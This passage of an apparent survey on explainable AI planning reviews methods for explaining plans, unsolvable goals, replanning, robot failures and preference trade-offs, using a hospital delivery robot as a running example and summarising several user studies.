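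The study also can't show whether an alternative plan explains anything, because both groups received alternative plans. It tests whether highlighting helps. It measured how satisfied participants were but did not test what they had understood. In written comments, some participants with the full system said the comparisons were useful, but they also wanted reasons. One expected a good explanation to give "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

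### When a worse alternative explains little

A planner can justify its plan by showing someone a worse alternative. This works for the hospital robot because there are only two usable routes and the planner has compared both. In larger problems, the planner often can't guarantee that either plan is the best available, so the alternative may look worse only because the planner did a poor job of finding it.

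The performance tests in Krarup and colleagues' paper show how often planners miss better plans. They generated 840 random questions about plans for crew schedules, depots and lifts, and gave the planner a few minutes for each. The constraints usually made little difference to the planning time. But on the harder problems, the plan for the restricted model was often better than the original, by about a third in length at most, although a constraint can only remove options. When this happens, the answer to "why didn't you do that?" is that there was no good reason, and the user should take the new plan. Krarup and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage of their approach, but it also means that a user who sees a worse alternative can't be sure that a better one doesn't exist.

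The same applies when the planner returns nothing. In 86 of the 840 cases, it neither found a plan within the time limit nor proved that none existed. "I can't find a plan that does this" is then true, but a user could easily take it to mean that no such plan exists.

Even an optimal alternative may be a poor example of what the user had in mind. In one of the warehouse questions, the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare a shelf that the plan never uses. In the planner's alternative, Tom takes a detour to prepare the shelf and then carries on as before. Krarup and colleagues developed a stricter compilation, which requires the forced action to contribute to a goal through a chain of effects and preconditions. Tom then prepares the shelf, puts a pallet down on it and picks the pallet up again before delivering it. Each of these actions supports the next, but the group as a whole is still useless.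 Krarup and colleagues leave a full solution to future work, and point out that the user may have had a purpose that isn't among the planner's goals.

The two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question. If a hospital has many robots, forcing one to take the lift might lead the planner to reorder half the deliveries, perhaps only because it searched in a different order. A nurse comparing the two schedules can't easily tell which changes were needed for the robot to take the lift.

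All of this assumes that the program has the right foil. If the nurse expected the robot to take the main corridor, "the lift would have cost 11" is true but doesn't answer her question, and she may think the robot has overlooked the obvious route. She knows of only two other routes, so the robot can cover both by saying that the main corridor is closed and the lift would disturb sleeping patients. With more alternatives, the robot would have to ask which one she expected.

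### What an alternative would rule out

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, object to using a single alternative plan as an explanation because it may differ from the original in unrelated ways. They look instead for what all the alternatives have in common. When a user asks "why not p?", their system lists the other desirable things that p would rule out.

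A plan property is anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as "package 0 reaches its destination". Let Π now stand for the set of all plans that achieve the compulsory goals within a cost limit b, and M(p) for the plans in Π that have property p. Then

p entails q if M(p) ⊆ M(q)

or, in words, if every plan that has p also has q. The entailments that matter most here are exclusions, in which achieving the goals in a set A means giving up at least one goal in a set B. In one of their examples, a truck has 13 units of fuel and three packages to deliver. If a user asks why it doesn't deliver package 0, the answer is that it would then have to leave behind package 1 or package 2. With 16 units of fuel, this conflict disappears.

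The hospital robot needs a cost limit for this, say 11. The medicine must reach the ward, and the optional properties are "drives to the lift" and "stays away from the sleeping patients". Within a limit of 11, the only plan that goes to the lift is the lift route, which passes the patients. So the answer to "why no lift?" is that the robot could not have gone to the lift and also stayed away from the patients. This gives the nurse a reason, which she could not get from comparing 11 with 9. At a limit of 15 the exclusion no longer holds, because the robot could drive to the lift, turn round and take the outer corridor. That plan is pointless, but the exclusion has to hold for every plan within the limit.

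Eifler and colleagues compute the exclusions by finding the minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan could if any one goal were dropped. These subsets are enough because A excludes B exactly when no plan achieves all the goals in A and B together. One algorithm starts with all the optional goals and uses a planner to check whether they are achievable together. If they aren't, it tries every set with one goal fewer, and continues down each branch until it reaches a solvable set. The other algorithm starts with no goals and adds them one at a time. In the worst case, the number of planner calls doubles with every additional goal. Answering a single question takes less computation, because the goals in the question become compulsory and the search only has to cover the rest.

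The original paper covers properties that describe which goals a plan achieves and which actions it uses. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues added faster algorithms and more powerful properties, so users can also ask about the order of events.

This approach has its own weaknesses. To report an exclusion, the system has to establish that no plan achieves the goals together, which is often much harder than finding one example. The answer can only mention properties that someone has entered, so if nobody had listed the sleeping patients, the robot would have had nothing to report about the lift. The answer also doesn't show how far a plan exceeds a limit, so a route just over the cost limit looks the same as one at ten times the limit. Combining this approach with example plans seems natural, and *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*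 (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) suggests it for future work.

They also built a web tool for plan properties and ran the first user study of the approach. The six participants were all planning researchers from their own group who already knew the framework. Each had up to ten attempts to choose delivery goals worth as many points as possible. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, in 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten attempts. These results suggest that asking questions helps, but six people are far too few to confirm it.

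The more useful result may have been a complaint that the tool could only answer questions about an existing plan. Nearly all the participants started by choosing a set of goals that the trucks could not achieve together, so they had no plan to ask about when they most wanted an explanation.

### A language model between the user and the planner

Fouilhé and colleagues filled this gap in 2026. Their system answers six types of question, which they collected in interviews with future users at a manufacturing company. If the chosen goals can't all be achieved together, the user can ask why, or how to fix the problem. If there is a plan, the user can ask why it leaves out a goal, what would happen if that goal were compulsory, whether the goal can be added, and how to add it.

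The "how" questions need a second kind of answer, a minimal correction set. This is a set of goals such that giving up all of them makes the rest achievable, but giving up only some of them does not. It must contain at least one goal from every conflict. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match overlap. The conflict is {dinner, match}, and the two corrections are {dinner} and {match}. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system can reply that they would have to give up the match.

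Separate copies of a language model handle the conversation. One works out the type of question and the goals it refers to, another puts the computed answer into ordinary language, and a third suggests questions to users who struggle to think of any. The language model can misread a question or word an answer badly, but the planner still makes the plans and a separate algorithm still works out which goals conflict.

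In the main study, 131 lay participants planned a family's afternoon. They had 15 minutes to choose from 19 activities worth different numbers of points. The maximum score was 27, and high scores earned a bonus payment. The activities had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 corrections, so nobody could have read them all. Sixty-six participants used the language model, and the other 65 picked questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates.

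| | Language model | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum of 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores were practically the same, but people who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several queries to the program that finds the conflicts, so they didn't necessarily need less information. On average, each person asked 11.4 questions, which led to 41.7 queries. A popular suggestion was "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?", which checks all the remaining goals at once. Of the questions in this group, 61.7% came from the suggestions.

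In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help those who engage with them. That is possible, but people who try harder would probably both ask more questions and score higher, and the study cannot separate these two explanations.

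Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because, they report, a 2022 study had already found that explanations of goal conflicts were more effective than none. They checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, had correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91. This is a small model from April 2025, so a current one would probably do better. They did not check whether the final answers correctly summarised the conflicts, which matters more because a user cannot easily notice a fluent but wrong summary.

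The participants never saw the plans. They chose goals and found out which ones could be achieved together, so we can learn from the study about choosing goals, but very little about whether someone like the nurse would understand why a robot took a particular route.

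## Why a goal cannot be reached and why a plan changes

If the nurse tells the robot to use the main corridor, no plan meets her demand, and she may well ask, "Why can't you do that?" The robot can answer questions about an existing plan by pointing to its steps, but here it has no steps to point to. The claim that no plan exists covers every possible sequence of actions, and the planner's only grounds for it are that it searched them all, or ruled out whole groups at once, and found nothing.

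According to Fox and colleagues, it is easy to explain why an action can't run when one of its preconditions is false, because existing plan-checking software reports which one. The harder case is an action that can run but makes the goal unreachable afterwards. They consider it extremely challenging to turn the exhaustive search that shows this into a short, clear argument. Planners are also generally poor at proving that a task is unsolvable, so Fox and colleagues suggest borrowing from model checking, which is used to verify hardware and software. A model checker can test whether the goal is false in every reachable state. If the goal is true in one of them, the counterexample the checker finds is a plan. Otherwise, no plan exists, but they concede that proving this still doesn't explain why.

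For some tasks, it may be impossible to prove that no plan exists. Sarwar works on hybrid systems, in which quantities such as speed or water level change continuously between discrete actions. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine whether a plan exists for every problem. When a planner finds no plan, it may therefore be unclear whether none exists or the planner has reached this limit.

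### Excuses

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) draws on a project to build a household robot whose sensors often failed, for example by missing an object on a table. When the planner then found no plan, the researchers wanted the robot to tell its user what was wrong. They define an excuse as a change to the starting state that would make the task solvable. A robot that can't tidy the kitchen table might report that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked.

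An excuse may add objects, since the robot may have overlooked some. It may not change any fact that could help satisfy the goal, because otherwise the robot could always give the unmet goal as its excuse, for example that it can't tidy the table because the table isn't already tidy. Göbelbecker and colleagues also don't allow changes to the actions, mainly because there are far more ways to change those.

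To handle the nurse's demand, the program adds "main corridor done" to the goal, as in the compilation for the lift. The robot is not allowed to propose a starting state in which that fact is already true. Changing the main corridor from closed to open is enough, so the excuse is "I could use the main corridor if it were open."

Usually there are several excuses to choose from. In one of their examples, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads there, but it is locked and its key is in room 2. Door 2 leads to room 2, but it is also locked, and its key is in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues rank the possible excuses as follows:

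- An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of the change would do. Moving both keys to room 0 is not acceptable, because moving either one is enough.
- An acceptable excuse is good if no better excuse accounts for it. Unlocking door 1 is not good, because the robot could do that itself if door 2 were unlocked.
- A good excuse is perfect if it has the lowest cost, given a cost for changing each fact.

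Two excuses can explain each other. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch the first key, enter room 1 and pick up the second key. If it already had the second key, it could unlock door 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and count both excuses as good.

Their program finds excuses with an ordinary planner. It adds special actions that change the starting facts. These actions can run only before the first normal action, and their costs are so high that the planner avoids them where possible. The special actions in the resulting plan are the excuse. They tested the program on competition problems from which they had randomly deleted facts and objects. For one badly damaged delivery problem, a fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while a search that guarantees the lowest cost took 29 minutes to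 find one with a cost of 4.5.

### Whether an excuse explains anything

*Why Couldn't You do that?* objects that excuses identify what would make a task solvable but give no intuitive explanation of why it isn't. The published version, *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* by Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), says only that an excuse may not be enough in complex cases. This milder claim seems right. The excuse "if it were open" does explain the problem to the nurse, because it corrects her belief that the main corridor was open.

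An excuse works less well as an explanation when several changes would each be enough to make the goal reachable. Suppose a flood closes the outer corridor and the lift breaks down on the same morning, so the robot can't reach the ward. It could get there if the outer corridor were dry, if the lift worked, if the main corridor were open, or if it had a badge for the service door. If the changes are ranked by how easily the staff could make them, the perfect excuse is the badge. This is useful advice, since somebody could fetch one. But the robot has never had a badge and still delivered medicine yesterday, so the missing badge doesn't explain what changed today. If asked why the medicine is late, most people would mention the flood and the lift.

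The lowest-cost change is the best candidate for a repair, but whether it is also the cause depends on what people expected. Göbelbecker and colleagues recommend such changes, which they call excuses, mainly for debugging a model and deciding what help to ask for. For those purposes, it hardly matters whether the excuse is the cause.

### A simpler task that is still unsolvable

Sreedharan and colleagues remove details from the model to find what makes a goal unreachable. Deleting a fact, along with every precondition and effect that mentions it, cannot make a solvable task unsolvable, because every plan for the full task still works in the simplified one. So if the simplified task is unsolvable, the full task is too, and the remaining details are enough to show why.

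Their program assumes that the user is unaware of some details, since the user thinks the task can be done, but it doesn't need a list of them. It starts by removing every detail the user might not know, then searches for the set that takes the least explaining and makes the task unsolvable when restored. An unsolvable task has no plans to extract subgoals from, so the program uses a slightly simpler, solvable version and finds subgoals there, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. It tests these in order in the unsolvable version and reports the first one that the agent can't reach.

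In the main example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, and reports that it can't. The operator asks why it doesn't take the rock from one waypoint and the soil from another. The operator might be unaware of the rough terrain, of which rovers carry the right equipment, or of the limits on storing samples. Adding the terrain alone to the operator's model makes the task unsolvable there, so the answer leaves out equipment and storage and is simply that the rover can't cross certain stretches and therefore can't reach the rock.

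For the nurse's demand, the doubtful details are the corridor closure and the badge requirement. With both removed, the robot drives down the main corridor. Restoring the badge requirement changes nothing, but restoring the closure makes the demand impossible to meet, so the robot should mention only the closure. The first unreachable subgoal is having driven down the main corridor, which repeats the demand. For a single closed corridor, the nurse therefore learns no more from this method than from the excuse.

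The two methods differ more when the obstacle is further from what the user asked about. In a dialogue that Sreedharan and colleagues wrote for their user study, Bob plans to send a package by several trucks and a train, and Alice asks him to use a plane. An excuse might be that this would work if one of the trucks had more fuel. The explanation from their method is instead that the package can't reach the airport because fuel is limited. Every plan that uses the plane needs the package at the airport, so none of them can work.

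About 120 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read dialogues like this and chose between three explanations. In one comparison, with 39 usable responses, 95% preferred an explanation that included the unreachable subgoal, with or without an example of a failed plan, to one that described three failed plans. In the other, with 60 usable responses, about 75% chose an explanation that included the subgoal over one that only showed how a single plan fails. That is only slightly above the 67% expected if people chose at random, because two of the three options included the subgoal. The study also measured only which explanations people preferred, not which they understood best.

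The method simplifies some tasks much more than others. Sreedharan and colleagues measure the size of an explanation roughly by how many places in the model it covers. For a set of satellite problems, the explanations averaged 6, compared with 43.6 for the full model. For one set from a 2016 competition on unsolvable problems, they averaged 842.8, compared with 881.2 for the full model.

Sarwar and Rajarshi Ray apply a similar idea to hybrid systems in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025). A waypoint is a set of states that every valid plan would have to pass through. They use waypoints to break the unsolvable task into smaller ones and present one of these as the explanation.

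### Certificates of unsolvability

Excuses and simplified tasks both rely on the planner being right that no plan exists, but it may have a bug. The 2016 competition disqualified a planner from a whole group of problems if it wrongly declared one of them unsolvable, to discourage guessing. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, wanted planners to supply evidence that a separate program could check. Their certificate is a set of states with three properties:

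1. The starting state is in the set.
2. No state in the set satisfies the goal.
3. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

If a set of states contains no goal state and no action leads out of it, an agent that starts in the set can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has at least one such set, namely all the states the agent can reach. The difficulty is describing the set compactly enough for a program to check it in a reasonable time.

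For the nurse's demand, the set can be all the states in which the main corridor is closed and the robot has not driven down it. The starting state is in this set. No state in the set satisfies the demand, which requires the robot to have driven down the corridor. No action leads out of the set, because the robot can't open the corridor or drive down it while it is closed. This certificate is short enough to serve as an explanation too, but for larger tasks the set is usually described by a long logical formula or a large diagram of yes/no tests, which few people would want to read.

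Eriksson and colleagues tried their approach on 702 unsolvable tasks. With the more successful of two search methods, an ordinary planner proved 223 of them unsolvable. A version that also wrote certificates proved 191, and the checking program confirmed 155 of these within its limits on time and memory. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, later presented a more flexible alternative, which derives unsolvability step by step from smaller statements that a program can verify. These proofs are useful mainly to people who build planners or have to vouch for them, while a user such as the nurse would still want the concrete reason, that the corridor is closed.

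### Watching the facts that a plan relies on

When something unexpected happens during the trip, the nurse may ask why the robot needs a new plan or why it is keeping its current one.

Fox and colleagues recommend a method from ROSPlan, a system that connects planners to robots. Once there is a plan, ROSPlan lists the preconditions of the plan's actions that no action can change, along with the objects they mention. It leaves out facts such as the robot's position, which the plan is supposed to change. Whenever the robot learns something new, ROSPlan checks it against the list and alerts the planner if anything on the list has changed.

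Suppose each leg of the outer corridor requires a clear floor, and driving back along the first leg costs 4. The list then contains "first leg clear" and "second leg clear".

| What happens | On the list? | What the robot should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bed blocks the second leg while the robot is on the first | Yes | Replan, because the rest of its route is blocked |
| A trolley blocks the lift | No | Carry on, because its route doesn't use the lift |
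| The main corridor reopens when the robot has finished the first leg | No | Carry on, because the remaining leg costs 5 and going back would cost 4 + 4 = 8 |
| The main corridor reopens just before the robot sets off | No | Replan, because the main corridor costs 4 and the outer corridor 9 |

In the first two cases, the list also provides the explanation, since it shows whether the plan relied on the fact that changed.

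In the last case, the robot would set off along the outer corridor even though a better route had just opened, because it uses the list only to check whether its current plan still works. To detect the new route, the program would also have to monitor the facts that ruled out better plans. Because the program makes the list once, for the whole plan, a bed left on the first leg after the robot has passed would trigger a pointless alert unless the program removes the facts for completed actions.

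Delays are a common reason to ask why a robot is not replanning. Fox and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle slowed by an unexpected current. They suggest using temporal networks, which record the shortest and longest time allowed between events, to show whether the rest of the plan can still meet its deadlines.

### Explaining a change of plan afterwards

If the bed does block the second leg, the robot has to drive back to the pharmacy and take the lift. The trip then costs 4 + 4 + 11 = 19, which looks absurd to anyone who didn't see the bed. The robot can't justify this route by comparing it with alternatives in any single model, because the best route costs 9 in the original model and 11, using the lift, in a model that includes the bed from the start. To explain the trip, the robot has to describe both plans and what happened in between, which requires the kind of log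 that Langley and colleagues recommend.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a rover that can explain why it changed its plan. The rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its sensors indicate an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the rover can use its log to reply that it detected an obstacle on the way to B and is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could also show a picture of the obstacle. This seems particularly useful because the log only proves that the rover believed there was an obstacle, and the operator can check the picture to see whether there was one.

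A robot might also explain a change before anyone asks. The method in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) predicts which actions will surprise people. It assumes that people expect an action if it follows directly from an order they gave, it usually goes with the previous action, or they have seen the same sequence before. Whenever the robot adopts a new plan, the program marks the surprising actions, and the robot explains each one just before performing it. The hospital robot would then explain why it was turning round at the far corner, but not why it was entering the lift after driving up to it.

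### When the robot itself fails

Robots also fail in ways that have little to do with the plan, such as by dropping something. Explaining these failures has to start with a diagnosis. *RAIDER* (2025) presents a language-model agent that investigates failed actions by asking itself questions and calling software tools to check the answers. Its explanations were correct in 88.83% of cases. Nearly half of its errors came from leaving out a necessary check, such as whether another object was in the way, and about a quarter came from drawing the wrong conclusion despite having the information it needed.

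*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) treats a failure as a sign that the robot and its user understand the situation differently. If the user can see a mug that the robot has failed to detect, the robot explains the difference and suggests how to fix it. The tests compare the system's responses with expected answers in 40 cases, 16 of them about suggested fixes.

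It is less clear whether explaining a failure helps people. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot that was made to fail in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards it either ignored the failure or apologised. When it apologised, it said either that something might have gone wrong or what had gone wrong. If it said what had gone wrong, it also corrected the error, except after freezing, when there was nothing to correct.

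The robot got higher trust ratings if it acknowledged misplacing a piece or failing to pick one up than if it ignored the failure. But saying what had gone wrong, even together with a repair, was not measurably better than a vague apology. After the robot froze, none of the responses made a significant difference.

This is only weak evidence that specific explanations are useless. About 18 people saw each combination of failure and response, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The explanations were also rather poor. After misplacing a piece, the robot said that it had made a wrong decision and put the object in the wrong location, which participants could already see. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier study that found detailed explanations more effective than generic acknowledgements. The type of robot may matter too. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*,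 Yadollahi, Dogan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from the robot Pepper had little effect on people's attitudes. They suggest that the effect of explanations depends on a robot's body, its style of interaction and people's expectations of it.

Trust may also recover without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot moving objects and then chose to bet on either the robot or a coin lottery, with $2 of their payment at stake. They were fairly forgiving when the robot smoothly carried out the wrong plan, and they regarded it as reliable again once it succeeded, whatever the earlier failure had been. If a later success is enough to restore trust, then trust ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation was informative. A better test is whether people can fix the problem. LeMasurier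 (2024) cites earlier research in which explanations that included the robot's previous actions let non-experts find and fix its errors.

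## Justifying a plan by its goals and preferences

Even if the trip goes smoothly, the nurse may want the robot to justify its route. It could tell her what each leg was for, why the route was better than taking the lift, or how its planner found the route. In a 2024 talk that Baier and colleagues summarise, Langley called these structural, preference and process explanations, and said that they store different information about an agent's decisions.

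| Account | Question it answers | The robot's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | What was the first leg for? | It leads to the far corner, where the second leg to the ward begins |
| Preference | Why was this route better than the lift? | It costs 9, and the lift costs 11 because of the noise penalty |
| Process | How did the planner find this route? | It worked out both usable routes and kept the one with the lower cost |

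Each account can change while the others stay the same. If the hospital lowered the noise penalty from 5 to 4, the number in the preference account would change, but the first leg would still serve the same purpose. If the hospital installed a planner that searched in a different order, only the process account would change.

People tend to combine several kinds of explanation in a single answer. Many participants in the first study of *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) did so even though each prompt asked for one particular kind. A robot could do the same, but it needs different information for each kind. A structural explanation needs only the plan and the model. A preference explanation also needs an alternative to compare with the plan, and a process explanation needs a record of the search.

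### What an action is for

The usual way to produce a structural account is to trace causal links. A causal link connects two actions through a fact: the earlier action makes the fact true, the later one requires it, and no action in between makes it false. To explain an action, a program looks for later actions that rely on its effects, then for actions that rely on theirs, until it reaches the goal. For the first leg of the outer corridor, the chain is:

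1. The first leg makes "the robot is at the far corner" true.
2. The second leg requires that fact and makes "the robot is on the ward" true.
3. Unloading requires the robot to be on the ward, and it puts the medicine there, which is the goal.

Chakraborti and colleagues trace this method to work by Seegebarth and colleagues in 2012 and Bercher and colleagues in 2014. In a long plan, one action may support dozens of later ones, and the 2012 paper has no rule for choosing which links to mention. Later researchers found ways to minimize the explanation. The method also works for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones.

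Bercher and colleagues put these explanations into an assistant that guided people through setting up a home theatre. They reported that the assistant was useful, particularly to people who knew little about the equipment. But the assistant also made the plans and repaired them when something went wrong, which could be useful even without explanations.

A causal trace can't explain to the nurse why the robot chose its route over the lift route, because the lift route has an equally good trace. Its first leg takes the robot to the lift, its second leg takes it to the ward, and unloading achieves the goal. The program builds traces from the preconditions, effects and goal, not the costs, so changing the noise penalty to 50 would not change either trace.

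Justifying an action by its links to the goal can even make a pointless action look useful. Suppose the robot drives from the pharmacy to the lift and back before taking the outer corridor. It must be at the lift to drive back, and at the pharmacy to take the outer corridor. An unbroken chain therefore links the trip to the lift to the goal, and the trip's stated purpose is to let the robot drive back.

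Langley found the same gap in two earlier systems, from 1994 and 2004, whose agents carried out simulated military missions. The agents recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and could answer counterfactual questions. They linked their actions to objectives but did not explain why some activities were preferable to others.

This gap hardly matters if there is only one valid plan, because the explanation then doesn't need to cover the agent's preferences. If the lift were out of order, the outer corridor would be the robot's only route, and the nurse would only need to know where it leads and why the other routes are unusable.

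### Splitting the cost into parts

"It costs 9 and the lift costs 11" is a preference account, but the nurse can't do much with it, since she thinks the lift costs 6. It becomes much clearer when the robot splits the totals:

| | Travel | Noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer corridor | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Lift | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Effect of switching to the lift | −3 | +5 | +2 |

The lift saves 3 in travel but adds 5 in noise, so switching to it would be worse by 2. The nurse can see that she was right about the travel and that the disagreement is only about noise.

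The same method works for policies, where the robot has to compare expected totals. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected total cost of kind c if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The overall expected cost is then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where the sum runs over the kinds of cost. To explain why it chose a rather than b, the agent lists the difference Q_c(s, b) − Q_c(s, a) for each kind. This is called reward decomposition, because the researchers who developed it work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Juozapaitis and colleagues for it.

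All the parts have to describe the same policy. If the robot computed the lowest travel cost and the lowest noise cost separately, it would get 6 (from the lift) and 0 (from the outer corridor), but no usable route has a total cost of 6.

With many criteria, the list of differences gets too long to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Suppose a more elaborate model gave the outer corridor an advantage of 5 on noise, 2 on collisions and 1 on battery wear, and a disadvantage of 3 on travel and 1 on tyre wear. The disadvantages add up to 4, so the noise advantage alone outweighs them, and the robot can leave collisions and battery wear out of its explanation.

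Reward decomposition also requires the designer to keep the parts separate. The robot's model stores the second leg of the lift route as 3 for travel plus 5 for noise. If the designer had entered 8 instead, the robot would make the same choice but could not give noise as the reason.

### Explaining a trade-off

Sukkerd and colleagues' delivery robot usually can't minimise travel time, collisions and intrusiveness all at once. Garlan (2021), in *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, writes that people find such plans hard to understand because actions have long-term consequences, the objectives interact, and the best solution may be unintuitive. Sukkerd and colleagues designed explanations that describe how the plan affects each objective. The explanations then describe alternatives that would do better on one objective but worse on another, and state that the robot did not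 consider the gain worth the loss.

The hospital robot might explain, "The lift would reduce travel from 9 to 6, but it would take me past sleeping patients. I decided that the shorter trip was not worth the noise." When Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on people in a robot navigation task, the explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the robot's trade-offs and their confidence in that understanding.

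It helps to describe each objective in its own units, such as minutes or the number of patients the robot passes, because a weighted penalty mixes facts with value judgements. A noise penalty of 5 could mean five sleeping patients at 1 each, or one patient whose sleep the hospital considers especially important. If three of the five patients go home, the penalty falls to 2 and the robot should switch to the lift. If the penalty is for the one patient, the robot should keep avoiding the lift for as long as that patient is there. The nurse can't tell which case applies from the total alone, and neither can the robot if its model contains only the total.

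All of this assumes that someone has specified the agent's objectives and how much each one matters. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) studies agents whose priorities have to be inferred from their behaviour. Its method builds a graph from observations of the agent and uses it to estimate the agent's intention to fulfil a desire, defined as the probability that the agent will fulfil it. In one example, a self-driving car is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in, and it brakes sharply. The method can attribute the stop to the car's high intention to avoid collisions.

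A low intention can mean that the agent is either unwilling or unable to fulfil the desire. The hospital robot has an intention of 0 for both the main corridor and the lift. Montese therefore adds the potential intention, which is the highest probability of fulfilling the desire that the agent could reach if it chose all its actions for that purpose. This is still 0 for the main corridor, which is closed, but it is 1 for the lift, so the robot could have used the lift and chose not to.

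Montese knows of no existing method that answers questions about how an agent reasons about several intentions at once. This seems slightly too strong, since a trade-off explanation does something similar when the objectives and weights are known. But the claim holds if an agent has learned its behaviour and has no readable list of objectives, because a trade-off explanation then has nothing to split into parts.

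### Reasons instead of numbers

According to research by the psychologist Bertram Malle, people justify their choices by referring to beliefs, desires and valuings (how much they like an action or its result). They rarely justify a choice by adding up costs. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, by Michael Winikoff, applies Malle's ideas to software agents that already work with beliefs, desires and intentions.

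The method uses a goal-plan tree, in which a top-level goal branches into smaller goals and eventually into actions. Some goals require the agent to complete all their branches, and others require it to choose one. If a branch has a condition, the agent can choose that branch only when the condition holds.

In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

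If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the program walks up the tree from that action and collects six factors. If they ask "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", it keeps only two:

| Factor | Type | Why it is in the full answer | Kept with the foil? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | The card serves this goal | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Without it, the action was impossible | Yes |
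| A staff card was available | Belief | Kitchen coffee requires one | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | This ruled out office coffee | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Both cards were available | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Both kinds were available | No |

The program leaves out "I wanted coffee" even from the full answer, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative. When there is a foil, it removes everything above the point in the tree where the two actions separate, since that part applies to both. Either card works for kitchen coffee, so wanting kitchen coffee can't explain the choice between them. The program assumes that the questioner accepts everything the agent did before the action in question, because otherwise they would have asked about an earlier action.

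Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations of their actions are than full ones. The typical length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full ones had more than about ten factors.

How much a foil helps depends on where it branches off from the actual action in the tree. If someone asks the coffee agent why it got its own card instead of going to the shop, the two actions separate at the top. By the paper's definition, all six factors then stay in the answer, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop.

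The same thing happens with the hospital robot, whose tree contains just one choice, between four routes. The full answer to "Why did you take the outer corridor?" has four factors:

- The robot wanted to deliver the medicine by the outer corridor.
- The main corridor was closed.
- The robot had no badge for the service door.
- It preferred the outer corridor to the lift.

Naming the lift as the foil removes none of these, although the last one would be enough on its own. But the extra detail could be useful here, since the nurse also hears that the main corridor is closed.

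The valuing itself also explains rather little. "I preferred the outer corridor to the lift" just restates the choice unless the robot also says what it disliked about the lift. The trees can store the effects behind a preference, such as the quality of each coffee, and the program can then include them in its explanation.

### Which reasons people prefer

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people which of these ingredients they want in an explanation. Participants, mostly recruited through universities and social media, imagined that they usually walk or cycle home, but that today a phone assistant called SAM has bought them a bus ticket without asking. They then rated and ranked five explanations made up of beliefs, desires, valuings and links.

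A link is a small structural explanation, such as SAM's statement that it bought the ticket so that the user could take the bus. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a checklist for assessing explanations, uses SAM as an example and classifies this statement as "Other" because it is not a belief, goal or preference.

| Ingredient | Example | Effect on the odds that people prefer the explanation |
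| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuing | The bus is faster than walking, and speed matters most to you | About 11 times higher |
| Belief | No bicycle was available | 2.3 times higher |
| Desire | I want to allow you to catch the bus | 1.7 times higher |
| Link | I needed a ticket so that you could take the bus | 69% lower |

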